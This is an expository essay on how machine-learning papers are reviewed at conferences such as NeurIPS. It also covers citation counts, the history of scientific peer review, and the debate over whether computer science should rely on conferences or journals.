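# Peer review, citation counts and open publication as ways to find important machine-learning research

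## How machine-learning papers are published and judged

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in most sciences publish their results in journals, but computer scientists usually publish at conferences. In machine learning, the papers that matter most to a researcher's career appear in the proceedings of a few large yearly conferences, above all NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

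The conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers in the field judge a paper before the conference publishes it. The reviewers are volunteers, and the big conferences reject about three papers in four. But much of the work that people use reaches them unreviewed, either as a preprint (a paper its authors make public before or without peer review) or as a post on a company's or researcher's blog.

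Machine learning also has journals, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which take submissions all year. Journal papers are a small part of the conferences. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) made room for 88 papers from three journals, alongside the thousands that its own reviewers had accepted.

### The route of one paper

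Suppose a doctoral student and two colleagues finish a paper in April 2026 on a cheaper way to train language models. They post it on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints. Its moderators check that submissions are fit to post but do not peer-review them. Within days, anyone can read, cite and build on the paper.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers allows authors to post a preprint under their own names without disqualifying their submission, though aggressively advertising a paper under review may break the rules. The handbook also treats arXiv papers the same as published ones when reviewers compare a submission with earlier work. The field's record of existing knowledge therefore includes many papers that no reviewer has approved.

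The team next picks a single conference, because NeurIPS can reject a paper that is submitted to another conference during its review. NeurIPS set a deadline of 4 May 2026 for abstracts, with the full paper due later. The full paper has nine pages of main text, plus references, appendices and a checklist covering topics such as reproducibility. The authors remove their names because the review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. Reviewers must not try to identify the authors, but a reviewer who happens to have seen the preprint may still review the paper.

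Reviewers then bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign them. Every submission also gets an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of submissions and recommends decisions. A senior area chair supervises about ten area chairs. Each submission normally gets at least three reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who chaired the 2021 conference, report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews by the time authors first saw the reviews. Committee members were unpaid.

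Each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives it an overall number, the review score. At NeurIPS in 2026, the review score ran from 1, for instance for a paper whose results are already well known, to 6, for a technically flawless paper with "groundbreaking impact". Most of the studies that test review scores use older data on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer who chooses 3, "fairly confident", acknowledges that they may not have checked the mathematics carefully.

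Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first meta-review, a short judgement on the paper and its reviews, to tell them what could still change the outcome. If the paper is likely to be rejected, the area chair may list objections too large to fix in time. If it is borderline, the area chair should ask a few questions that ought to get the paper accepted if the authors answer them well. NeurIPS expects area chairs to promise acceptance to relatively few papers at this stage.

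According to NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page, authors received their reviews in July and decisions on 24 September. Between those dates, authors can respond to each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not submit a revised paper. The reviewers and the area chair can ask them further questions, then discuss the paper privately. Reviewers may change their scores during this process, so studies often separate scores given before the exchange with authors (the rebuttal) from those given after it.

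The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection and discusses the decisions with the senior area chair. NeurIPS tells area chairs to give more weight to the reviewers' comments than to their scores, although area chairs seldom overrule reviewers who all agree. A journal editor can send a paper back for another round, but a conference's fixed date limits how much anyone can reconsider a decision. In 2025 some authors asked why they had no chance to answer objections that area chairs had raised on their own. The program chairs replied, in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), that allowing this fairly would add weeks to the schedule and derail the planning of the conference.

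If the paper gets in, the team will most likely present it as a poster. Of the 2,334 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2021, 2,019 were posters only, 260 were "spotlights" and 55 were talks. The reviews of accepted papers become public, without the reviewers' names.

If a conference rejects the paper, its authors can revise it and submit it elsewhere. ICLR takes submissions in the autumn and ICML in January, so the wait is short. NeurIPS treats resubmission as routine and instructs reviewers on what to do when they have already reviewed a paper for another conference. New reviewers may well reach a different decision. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee working independently rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. The arXiv version stays online throughout, and readers can keep citing it.

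### How many papers go through this

The procedure developed when the field was much smaller. In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs set aside a tenth of submissions, 166 papers, for an experiment, so the total that year was about 1,700. By 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues had 9,122 submissions to handle. The figures for 2017, 2023 and 2025 in the table below come from *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025). For 2026, the ICML figure of 24,661 submissions comes from the conference's fact sheet (ICML, 2026), and the NeurIPS total was given at the opening ceremony in Sydney, as reported in the Chinese press by 网易 in *投稿破 3 万、OpenAI 帮审稿* (2026).

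| Year | Submissions to NeurIPS | Submissions to ICML |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 1,700 | |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 1,676 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 6,538 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 12,107 |
| 2026 | 30,709 | 24,661 |

Submissions to ICML doubled in a single year, and submissions to NeurIPS grew by 42%. A paper that ICML rejects in the spring and NeurIPS receives in May is counted at both conferences, so resubmissions could account for some of the rise, but the totals don't show how much.

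The acceptance rate has hardly changed. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of submissions in 2021, 24.5% in 2025 and 25.7% in 2026. The number of accepted papers has therefore risen with the number submitted, reaching 7,899 at NeurIPS in 2026, more than twice as many as the conference received in 2017. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 33 forty-hour weeks, so the list of accepted papers is now too long for one person to read.

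The numbers of reviewers and area chairs at NeurIPS have grown somewhat faster than submissions. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, up from a little over 8,000 and 708 four years earlier. But Su and colleagues point out that machine-learning conferences now rely on graduate and even undergraduate students, many of whom have never published at the conference they are reviewing for.

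### What a citation count is

When researchers use or discuss an earlier paper, they list it among their references. A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it. The best-known sources of citation counts are two free search engines, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, the second of which belongs to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The conferences do not keep counts. Both search engines use software that gathers papers from across the web, reads their reference lists and, where it can, matches each entry to a paper it already holds. Preprints count both as citing papers and as cited ones, so a paper that every conference has rejected can still collect many citations.

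Software can fail to match two records of the same paper if its authors changed the title or added a colleague after a rejection, or if a name contains an accented letter. Su and colleagues wanted citation data for 2,592 papers submitted to ICML in 2023, and kept only those whose title and author list matched exactly. That rule and a requirement of at least two usable papers per author left them with 1,527.

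Citations were unevenly spread across those 1,527 papers, some accepted and some rejected. Over 16 months the papers received an average of 14.73 citations each, but half received about 4 or fewer, and only a quarter reached 11. The most-cited paper received 979. Twenty-two papers, about 1.4% of the sample, passed 150 citations, and the published figures imply that those 22 received at least a fifth of all the citations in the sample.

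Citations are spread so unevenly partly because papers differ enormously in how many people can use them. A dataset or training method that hundreds of later projects adopt receives a citation from each, while a small refinement of an existing method interests only a few specialists. The rest of the unevenness comes from a feedback loop that sociologists of science call cumulative advantage. Researchers find papers by following the references in other papers, so a paper with many citations is easier to find and collects more. An early lead can grow this way even if it came from luck or a famous name. Citations also follow the conference calendar. In the ICML sample, they arrived fastest in the months around the big submission deadlines, when researchers were finishing papers and filling in their references.

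Researchers who study citation impact (a paper's later citations, used as a stand-in for its importance) often put the counts on a logarithmic scale, because a few heavily cited papers would otherwise dominate the averages. An increase from 10 citations to 100 then counts the same as one from 100 to 1,000.

### Four jobs, and three meanings of "good"

Any system of scientific publishing has to spread results, certify that they are sound, direct readers' attention and give researchers credit for their careers. A printed journal did all four by accepting a paper. It printed the paper, vouched for it, put it before subscribers and added to the author's list of publications.

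In machine learning, distributing papers, certifying them and drawing attention to them have become separate jobs. A student who presents a poster at a conference in December may have put the paper on arXiv in April, so the conference is no longer needed to distribute it. The conference still certifies the paper and gives her a line on her CV. Organisers try to direct attention by giving some papers a talk or a spotlight, but readers also find papers through blogs, colleagues, social media and the reference lists of other papers.

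People who call a paper "good" may mean that it is correct, well made or important. A paper is correct if its proofs hold and its experiments support its claims. It is well made if the writing is clear, the comparisons are fair and the code runs. It is important if it changes what others know or can do. A paper that raises accuracy on a standard test from 91% to 92% can be correct and well made without being important. A clumsy paper with thin experiments can still be important if half the field is using its idea two years later.

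Reviewers have to combine all of this into one score. The NeurIPS scale places a technically solid paper with limited evaluation at the borderline, so reviewers can reject an important idea because of poor execution, and can presumably accept a minor one because of its polish. The organisers are aware of this risk and ask area chairs to protect unfashionable subjects and to remember that a new approach cannot be expected to beat the best existing results immediately.

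A patient reader can check a paper's correctness and workmanship from the text, but a reviewer can only guess at its importance, which depends on what other people do later. The disagreement over how to find good papers is therefore mainly about importance. It is hard to settle because importance has no direct measure, and citation impact, the usual substitute, is itself disputed.

Defenders of expert review hold that specialists who read a paper closely before publication are the best judges of whether it matters. Supporters of citation counts hold that only later use can show a paper's importance. Advocates of open publication want researchers to post everything immediately, on arXiv or a blog, and let readers find what is worth their time.

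## How peer review became the normal route to publication

Written reports from expert readers, known as referees, became a regular part of the journal *Philosophical Transactions* only in the 1830s, and many leading journals did not use them for more than a century after that. Many accounts date peer review to 1665, when Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, launched the *Transactions*. In *Peer Review* (2020), the historian Melinda Baldwin traces this story to a 1971 paper by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, and considers it mostly wrong.

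### Editors and learned societies before 1830

Oldenburg's main difficulty was finding enough to print. *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) used the Society's archive and found that he ran the journal as a private venture, collected material from correspondents across Europe and only occasionally relied on other people's judgement. He printed discussions of books, second-hand accounts of experiments and some of his own letters, according to Baldwin's *In referees we trust?* (2017).

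Not every historian accepts this picture. Gingras (2017), in *Peer review as conflict*, points to a minute of 1 March 1665 in which the Society's Council ordered some of its members to review the journal before licensing it. But licensing was part of a state censorship system aimed at sedition and heresy, and Moxham and Fyfe found hardly any trace of anyone scrutinising the *Transactions* under it. They know of no clear case in which the Council rejected a contribution. Gingras has better evidence from the Paris Academy of Sciences, where a committee was reviewing papers by the 1760s and told one author to add the citations a referee had asked for. In Edinburgh, a medical society was already passing papers to members who knew the subject in 1731. But these societies reviewed papers to protect their own reputations, and they mostly relied on their own members to do it.

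A satirist's attack led the Society to set up a selection committee for the *Transactions*. In 1751 John Hill, a botanist and actor who had failed to win election to the Society, published a mocking review of its works. He especially mocked a 1703 paper about hunting waterfowl in Ceylon, which described a hunter wading in up to his neck with a clay pot over his head. Readers assumed that the Society stood behind whatever the journal printed, so in 1752 the Society's Council took over the journal. The Council's members, sitting as a Committee of Papers, voted on each paper by secret ballot. They worked from abstracts, and the rules forbade discussion.

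This committee was lenient. Around 1800, about 65% of the papers read at the Society's meetings later appeared in the *Transactions* in some form. Much of the selection happened earlier, because a paper could be read at a meeting only if a fellow of the Society vouched for it. In a notice printed in every part of the journal from 1752 until 1957, the Society said that the committee chose papers for "the importance and singularity of the subjects" or for how well they treated their subjects, and that the Society did not answer for "the certainty of the facts". Officially, then, the committee judged whether a paper was interesting and left its correctness to the author, whereas many people now expect peer review mainly to check correctness.

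### The Royal Society's referees

In 1830 two fellows, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Granville, attacked the way the Royal Society was run. Granville argued that science had become too specialised for a committee of at most 21 people to judge everything it received. The following year William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, proposed that two fellows should study each paper and publish a joint, signed report. He and the mathematician John Lubbock were the first to try this, but they disagreed vehemently about the paper and struggled to draft a report that both would sign.

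The Society soon gave up joint verdicts and stopped publishing the reports. It continued to use written reports but kept them confidential, and from 1832 it expected one before printing a paper in the *Transactions*. Some reports were a single sentence long, while in 1877 Robert Clifton apologised for sending 24 pages on two optics papers, in a letter quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The early history of peer review* (2024).

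Moxham and Fyfe found that when these referees recommended publication, they often praised a paper's originality and significance. By the 1850s the *Transactions* printed only about 30% of what the Society received, partly to save money. Its papers were long and had expensive illustrations, and the Society had a cheaper periodical, the *Proceedings*, for shorter work. By the 1890s the Society was asking referees whether an author could manage with fewer pictures, and from 1907 it told them the estimated cost of printing. Publication also brought prestige, and fellows who wrote for the *Transactions* even got a discount on the life membership fee.

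The best-known failure of this system was the rejection of John Waterston's paper on the kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules. The Society's referees rejected the paper in 1845, and it stayed in the archive while James Clerk Maxwell developed the theory independently. Lord Rayleigh, who helped run the refereeing as the Society's secretary, published it in 1892. From this one case, he concluded that learned societies are reluctant to print "matter of uncertain value", and are therefore a poor outlet for speculative work by an unknown author.

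In the late nineteenth century, more journals were printing more papers, and the physiologist Michael Foster complained of "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science". Referees had previously only advised their own society on what might embarrass it, but scientists began to expect them to protect the scientific literature as a whole.

Many good journals did without referees' reports. The French Academy of Sciences founded its *Comptes rendus* in 1835 and skipped reports in order to publish quickly. The editors of *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine* decided for themselves what to publish. In 1902 the chemist Henry Armstrong, a member of the Royal Society's Council, called refereeing "an anachronism" and wanted the Society to consider appointing an editor.

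Germany's leading physics journal, the *Annalen der Physik*, rejected no more than 5 or 10% of submissions in the early 1900s, according to historians cited by Kennefick (2005) in *Einstein Versus the Physical Review*. Max Planck, who helped edit it, said he would rather be too gentle with a paper than suppress a strange opinion. His colleague Paul Drude once printed a paper that Planck thought worthless, because its author had appealed to him in person. Albert Einstein published all five of his famous 1905 papers in the *Annalen*.

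### Einstein and the *Physical Review*

By 1936 Einstein was living in Princeton and sending papers to the *Physical Review*, an American journal that used referees when its editor, John Tate, wanted a second opinion. On 1 June the journal received a paper by Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen, which apparently concluded that gravitational waves do not exist. Most physicists thought they must exist. Tate held the paper for more than a month, then sent it to Howard Percy Robertson, an expert on relativity, who returned ten pages of criticism.

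Einstein and Rosen had tried to find an exact description of plane gravitational waves and had run into a singularity, a place where the quantities in the equations break down. They took this as proof that such waves were impossible. But the singularity came from their choice of coordinates, much as longitude has no value at the North Pole although the ground there is normal. Robertson pointed out that cylindrical coordinates would remove it. Blum (2022), in *Einstein’s second-biggest blunder*, reread Robertson's report and concluded that Einstein and Rosen had probably made a slip in calculation rather than a conceptual error.

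Tate forwarded the comments on 23 July and asked for a response. Einstein withdrew the paper four days later. He wrote to Tate that he and Rosen "had not authorized you to show it to specialists before it is printed", and that he saw no reason to answer the "in any case erroneous" comments of an anonymous expert. He sent the paper to the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, which accepted it with the mistake still in it. That autumn Robertson befriended Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, and went over the argument with him. Infeld told Einstein, who said he had found an error himself the night before. Einstein then rewrote the paper in proof, with a solution for cylindrical waves that Robertson had helped him see. Einstein seems never to have learned that Robertson was the referee.

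Einstein's anger looks less like vanity given what he was used to. The Prussian Academy had published his papers without question, and Tate had probably never sent one to a referee before. The journal's logbook lists no referee for the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Rosen, which went to press the day after it arrived. Kennefick suggests the gravitational-wave paper may have been Einstein's only real encounter with anonymous review.

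Critics and defenders of peer review both tell this story. The papers that made Einstein famous had no anonymous referees, but his paper on gravitational waves did, and the referee caught its mistake. This is good evidence that a careful expert can check a paper's correctness. The case is more awkward for defenders on the question of importance, because Robertson could see that a wrong paper might still be useful to a field. His covering letter offered Tate the alternative of printing the paper with only its typographical errors corrected, because it was sure to provoke a lot of work on gravitational waves, "which might be a good thing".

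### Why outside review spread after 1945

The simplest cause was workload. After the Second World War, governments paid for more scientists, who wrote more papers. At the American weekly *Science*, members of the editorial board did all the refereeing until the 1950s. They then complained that judging hundreds of technical papers was "neither the best use of their time nor pleasant, satisfying work", and agreed to use outside experts. Alexander Gutman founded the *American Journal of Medicine* in 1946 and made nearly all its decisions alone, but by the 1960s he could not keep up either. The *Physical Review* did not make refereeing every paper its official policy until that decade.

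Specialisation made the editors' job harder still, because fewer of them could judge papers outside their own specialty. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Three myths about scientific peer review* (2009), adds another cause, the photocopier, which went on sale in 1959. The Royal Society's archive suggests how much copying mattered. In the nineteenth century, the two referees of a paper usually read the same manuscript one after the other, so that nobody had to copy it out by hand.

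Baldwin argues that scientists came to regard unrefereed journals as suspect because of public funding. Editors with too many papers needed help, but that doesn't explain why refereeing became a test of whether something counts as science. By 1953 the US government was spending 25 times as much on science as before the war, and by the 1970s some legislators wanted to know what the country was getting for it. Senator William Proxmire ridiculed individual grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much basic research. Congressman John Conlan accused the agency's staff of ignoring their referees and demanded the full reports, with the referees' names.

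Congress held six days of hearings on the matter in July 1975. The NSF refused to name its referees, but it agreed to show applicants the full reports and to set up an office to check that staff gave the reports proper weight. Nearly every witness defended review by fellow scientists, and one called it "an integral feature of 'the scientific method'". Such review let scientists promise Congress accountability while experts still made the decisions. The term "peer review" had described doctors assessing other doctors and committees assessing grants, and during the 1970s it also replaced "refereeing" at journals.

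Baldwin's account fits a pattern that the historian Alex Csiszar proposed in 2016. According to a summary by Harvard's Department of the History of Science, he argues that the turning points in refereeing came when the public standing of science was being renegotiated, as in the 1830s and the 1970s. But the hearings were about American grants, and extending the explanation to journals is partly an inference. *Nature*, a British journal, made refereeing standard practice in 1973, two years before the hearings. Moxham and Fyfe attribute that change to its new editor, David Davies, who wanted to free the journal from accusations of cronyism and elitism.

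Sources disagree about when *Nature* adopted peer review. Nielsen gives 1967, and other writers have repeated similar claims, but historians give 1973. *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research*, a history of the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, also gives 1973 and puts *The Lancet*'s adoption at 1976. *Nature* had sent some papers to referees before adopting peer review. *The Lancet* remained reluctant for years, and in 1989 its editors complained that Americans were asking "far too much" of peer review. They used more referees anyway, because they feared losing American authors and readers. By the 1990s few journals anywhere still published without peer review, and computer scientists had begun using it for their conferences.

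The double-blind review that NeurIPS uses is newer than refereeing. Some journals began hiding authors' names from referees in the mid-1950s, while the Royal Society, which wanted to know who its contributors were, continued to show the names.

### The argument from history

Critics of peer review argue that science does not need it to find important work, because much of the most celebrated science appeared before modern peer review and other scientists still recognised it. They conclude that science could save the enormous effort that goes into reviewing.

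Nielsen sees no sign that scientists in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were more confused than their successors about which results to trust. He thinks peer review is only a small part of how a field decides this, though he says much of the present system is worth keeping. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni goes much further in *The rise and fall of peer review* (2022), an essay on his blog Experimental History. He describes the past 60 years as a vast experiment on science, without a control group, and declares that it failed. He cites an estimate that scientists spend a combined 15,000 years on reviewing every year. He argues that such a huge intervention should have had a huge effect, and he can't find one. When scientists rate Nobel Prize-winning discoveries, they rate those from before peer review at least as highly as later ones.

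Some of the examples are sound. James Watson and Francis Crick announced the structure of DNA in *Nature* in 1953, twenty years before the journal routinely used referees. The chemist Dorothy Hodgkin did referee a manuscript on the structure that they sent to the Royal Society that year, but her report hardly helps the case for peer review. According to Horizons' *Peer reviews*, she wrote about 50 words and asked only for better photographs, because reflections of chairs in a perspex rod were confusing.

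One problem with the argument is that important papers were easier to find then. Early journals often had too little to print, and as late as 1938 the editor of *Science* got most of his articles by asking people for them. A physicist in 1905 could hope to follow the main journals of the field. Nobody can read all the papers that NeurIPS now accepts in a year, let alone all those it receives. This is a good reason to doubt that the old arrangements would work unchanged. Readers now need some filter, but it doesn't follow that the filter has to come before publication or that tired reviewers are a good one.

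The older system also reviewed papers. Fellows vouched for them, committees voted on them, and editors such as Planck and Tate were experts themselves. How much this weakens the critics' case depends on the journal. An editor who accepts nine papers in ten is keeping out nonsense, so readers of the *Annalen* mostly had to separate Einstein's papers from ordinary ones themselves. The *Transactions* was far more selective, and by the early twentieth century it printed only 12% of the papers the Society received. But it used referees, so its successes can't be credited to a system without them.

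A more serious problem is that a list of celebrated papers contains only the ones that somebody noticed. For every Einstein there may have been several authors whose work editors rejected or nobody read, and historians cannot count them. Waterston's case is known because Rayleigh searched for his paper. The same bias affects critics' favourite examples of peer review's failures, such as George Zweig's paper on quarks, which *Physical Review Letters* rejected. Quarks became well known anyway, so that rejection did limited harm. Nielsen concedes that nobody can list the discoveries that peer review did suppress.

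One of his examples shows that the old system could miss a major discovery too. In 1937, when its editors still made most decisions themselves, *Nature* turned down Hans Krebs's work on the citric acid cycle, which later won a Nobel Prize.

Peer review's late start is not by itself an argument against it. Randomised drug trials also became common only after the Second World War, and they are no less respected for it. A practice can begin for one reason and prove useful for another, as refereeing did several times at the Royal Society. Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review*, a reply to Mastroianni, recounts the 1975 hearings and still argues for strengthening peer review rather than replacing it.

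Mastroianni admits that much else changed after the war and that his experiment is "all confounded", which weakens his argument more than he allows. The number of scientists, the cost of research and perhaps the difficulty of the remaining problems all rose as peer review spread. If those changes made discoveries harder to make, peer review could have helped a good deal without any visible improvement. It could equally have done harm. Without a control group, the experiment can't show whether peer review worked.

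Scientists recognised a great deal of major work when outside refereeing was optional, so refereeing cannot be a precondition for finding it. Defenders of peer review can't appeal to an unbroken tradition going back to 1665. Nor can they appeal to an early trial of whether referees could spot important papers, because the journals that adopted refereeing were mostly trying to protect a reputation or get through a pile of manuscripts. But critics need to know how many important papers editors, referees and ordinary readers would each miss if they all sorted the same manuscripts, and journals never made that comparison in those three centuries.

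## The case against organising a field around conferences

Computer scientists chose conferences when their field was young and moving fast. Universities set up most computer science departments after 1950, so the field had few long-established, prestigious journals, and air travel made it easy to gather for a few days. A conference could review and print a paper within months, while a journal often took more than a year. Conferences dominated the field by the early 1980s, according to *Conferences vs. journals in computing research* (Vardi, 2009).

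The main obstacle to relying on conference papers was promotion, because university committees expected journal articles. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *Program Committee Overload in Systems*, describe how this obstacle disappeared in their own area, which covers operating systems, networks and other large pieces of software. After presenting a system at a good conference, most researchers started building the next one instead of writing the definitive journal article about the first. Departments did not want to lose promising young staff over this, so they explained the custom to their universities. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American departments, endorsed the custom in a memo on promotion. The association argued that, for experimental work at least, conferences published papers in about seven months, while journals took one to two years. It added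 that a conference paper got four or five reviews and a journal paper two or three.

### The 2009 debate

Vardi edited *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists. His May 2009 editorial opened with a joke about a drunk driver who hears on the radio that a car is driving on the wrong side of the highway, and thinks that lots of cars are. Vardi feared that computer scientists were like that driver, because he knew of no other science that published mainly at conferences.

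Vardi objected that conference committees work under too much pressure to referee carefully. Authors were supposed to expand their papers later for a journal, which would referee them carefully, but few did. Speed no longer justified relying on conferences either, because physicists got their results out faster by posting them on arXiv. Computer scientists who commented on a blog's extracts from Vardi's editorial disagreed about how bad the reviewing was. Several thought it was as thorough as a journal's. An anonymous theorist replied that committees in theoretical computer science had no time to check proofs, and knew of half a dozen cases where people still listed seriously mistaken conference papers on their CVs.

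In August 2009 the theorist Lance Fortnow told computer science to "grow up", in a column quoted in Vardi's *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research* (2010). Fortnow thought that committees favoured safe, technical papers over new directions, and that so many conferences had sprung up to rate papers that none brought the field together any more. According to Halpern and Parkes's *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (2011), he proposed holding conferences less often, accepting every reasonable paper, publishing no proceedings and leaving journals to rate the papers.

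Fortnow also pointed to the Gödel Prize, which honours outstanding papers in theoretical computer science. Nearly half of the winning papers had either been rejected at first by the top theory conferences or never appeared at them. This is suggestive, but the figure combines rejected papers with any that were never submitted.

Birman and Schneider worried most about who was doing the reviewing. Senior researchers had served on committees partly to argue about where the field was going. As submissions grew, each member read a smaller share of them and those arguments stopped. Serving became a chore that brought less prestige, so more of them declined to serve. Birman and Schneider called this "a sort of death spiral". Outside reviewers, some of them new doctoral students, reviewed papers in their place. Birman and Schneider asked what a "clear accept" can mean from someone who has read two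 or three of 200 submissions.

None of these critics wanted to abolish peer review. Vardi complained that conferences had compromised it, and he and Fortnow hoped that journals would do it properly. Someone could accept their whole case and still believe that experts who read a paper before publication are its best judges. Mastroianni's attack on peer review, by contrast, applies to journals as much as to conferences.

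### Working to a deadline

In the year before Lee (2018) wrote *Submit to journals*, the deadlines of the three big machine-learning conferences fell on 27 October, 9 February and 18 May. Although a team with a six-month project can skip a deadline, Lee argued that this calendar leads people to choose projects they can finish in about three months and neglect slower work, such as developing better measurements or laying theoretical foundations.

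Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and an adviser to both NeurIPS and ICLR, had students come to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could complete in two months. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (Bengio, 2020), he argued that deadlines encourage people to submit "half-baked work". Once a conference accepts a paper, they often move on to the next one without fixing it.

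Authors submit unfinished work because they lose little by doing so. Birman and Schneider recalled that the leading systems conferences once showed authors' names to the committee, and that every member read every paper. A sloppy submission could damage its author's reputation among the most important people in the field, and the author received only a few hasty sentences in return. Later the organisers hid the names and sent everyone detailed reviews, and new conferences gave authors more places to submit. Each change made the process fairer or easier for authors, but together they led researchers to submit rough drafts for feedback and revise them until a committee accepted them. Birman and Schneider suggested withholding detailed reviews from the bottom two-thirds of submissions.

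A single deadline also makes every reviewer busy in the same weeks. An area chair at a big conference has to find reviewers for a whole batch of papers at once, when other area chairs want the same people, and often settles for whoever is free, whereas a journal editor with one paper to place can wait for the right specialist. The deadline causes problems for authors too. Lee described colleagues competing for computers before a deadline and leaving them underused for weeks afterwards, and pointed out that people rushing to finish their own papers cannot help with anyone else's.

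Most of this evidence is testimony from insiders. They agree closely with one another, but they did not compare papers written to a deadline with papers written without one. Lee suggested that deep learning might be so competitive that researchers would publish even faster without deadlines to wait for, though she thought this unlikely.

### One decision, and then another committee

A journal referee can recommend a paper on condition that the authors clarify a proof or run another experiment, and then check that they did. Conference reviewers can usually only ask for such changes, so they must vote on the paper they have or on their guess about how the authors will improve it.

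Critics think that conference reviewing works against original papers. A committee that has to reject about three-quarters of its submissions needs reasons to reject, and flaws are the easiest reasons to find. Papers with new ideas tend to have flaws, because nobody has yet worked out the standard experiments or the right comparisons. A journal could ask for revisions, whereas a conference may reject such a paper in favour of a tidier, less ambitious one. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (Blockeel, Kersting and colleagues, 2012) reports that only one of 350 submissions to SIGMOD, a leading database conference, had a recommendation to accept from every reviewer in 2010. That is evidence that reviewers are harsh or disagree with each other, but not that they are biased against original work in particular.

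Researchers can send a rejected paper straight to the next conference, where new reviewers usually start from scratch. Lee called this "re-rolling the peer review dice". Wallach (2011), in *Rebooting the CS Publication Process*, noted that in early 2010 one security conference announced its decisions a week before another's deadline. A week is enough time to reformat a paper but not to do much new research.

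Suppose that every paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference, regardless of earlier rejections. The chance of four rejections in a row is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so about 68% of papers get in within four rounds, even though each conference rejects 75% of its submissions. Resubmission also adds to the reviewing. Out of 100 new papers, 75 go to a second conference, 56 to a third and 42 to a fourth, which makes 273 submissions. With three reviews each, that is about 820 reviews, compared with 300 if each paper were submitted only once.

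The rounds are not independent, because a rejected paper is more likely to be one of the weaker ones. *Computer Science Should Stay Young* (Barak, 2016) reports that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014, they agreed on about 83% of the rejections. A paper that one committee had rejected therefore had about a 17% chance with the other, rather than the 25% it would have had if the decisions were independent.

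A crude alternative is to assume that half of all papers have a 50% chance of acceptance at each attempt and the other half have none. A quarter of new papers still get in at the first attempt, and those rejected have a 17% chance at the second, as in 2014. The totals, however, are quite different.

| Conferences tried | Accepted so far, if every paper has a 25% chance each time | Accepted so far, if half have a 50% chance and half have none |
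|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 38% |
| 3 | 58% | 44% |
| 4 | 68% | 47% |

In the right-hand column, resubmission does some good, because nearly all of the papers that deserve an even chance eventually get in and none of the others do. But the others take up about two-thirds of all the reviewing if their authors keep trying. Real papers are more varied than either model allows. Authors improve their papers between rounds, which raises the totals, and some give up, which lowers them. The calculation is good evidence that resubmission multiplies reviewing work, but weaker evidence that persistence gets any paper published.

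### What conferences do well

The best reply to these critics came from Boaz Barak, a theorist who had edited for a journal and chaired the committee of the theory conference FOCS. As an editor, he spent much of his time chasing possible referees for each paper. He estimated that at that rate he would have needed decades to get through the papers he handled in six months at FOCS. A conference chair, by contrast, recruits a committee in advance, and its members know when their reviews are due.

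Barak also doubted that journals would produce more careful reviews. The average time spent reviewing a paper is the total hours a field's members will give to reviewing divided by the number of papers the field writes, whatever the venue. He had never heard a reviewer complain that conference schedules kept them from spending more time refereeing.

Journals would rely on the same tired reviewers as conferences, which is a strong reason not to expect better reviews, but the number of reviews needn't stay the same. Two referees who ask for changes to a paper already know it when they check the revision, whereas three new reviewers at the next conference have to work out from the beginning what it is about. A switch to journals could therefore save hours of reviewing, provided that journals let authors revise and authors didn't simply take rejected papers to another journal, as authors in other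 fields do.

The slowness of computer science journals was a problem for critics of the conference system. One reader, Jano van Hemert, told Vardi that most journals took at least a year to decide on a paper and would have to mature first. Vardi agreed that they were too slow and blamed computer scientists, himself included. He said that journals had no sharp deadlines, and that computer scientists took editing and refereeing for them less seriously than serving on a conference committee.

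Conferences also spread power among more people. A journal's board may serve for years, and if its tastes are narrow, it can keep out good work for that whole time. Conference committees change every year and include younger researchers, who can judge a batch of papers by comparing them even if they lack the experience to judge one alone. An author who meets a stubborn or hostile referee can try again with different people a few months later. One participant in a 2009 discussion of reform admitted that resubmission wasted reviewers' time, but thought that any new system might need to keep some kind of second chance.

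Barak found that he understood a paper's main ideas much better from a talk than from reading it, and thought that computer scientists gave better talks than people in journal-based fields because their careers depended on conferences. Grudin (2011), in *Technology, Conferences and Community*, saw the whole dispute as fundamentally about the field's sense of community. But people can meet without using the meeting to decide whose work counts, as Fortnow had proposed.

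### Plans for combining journals and conferences

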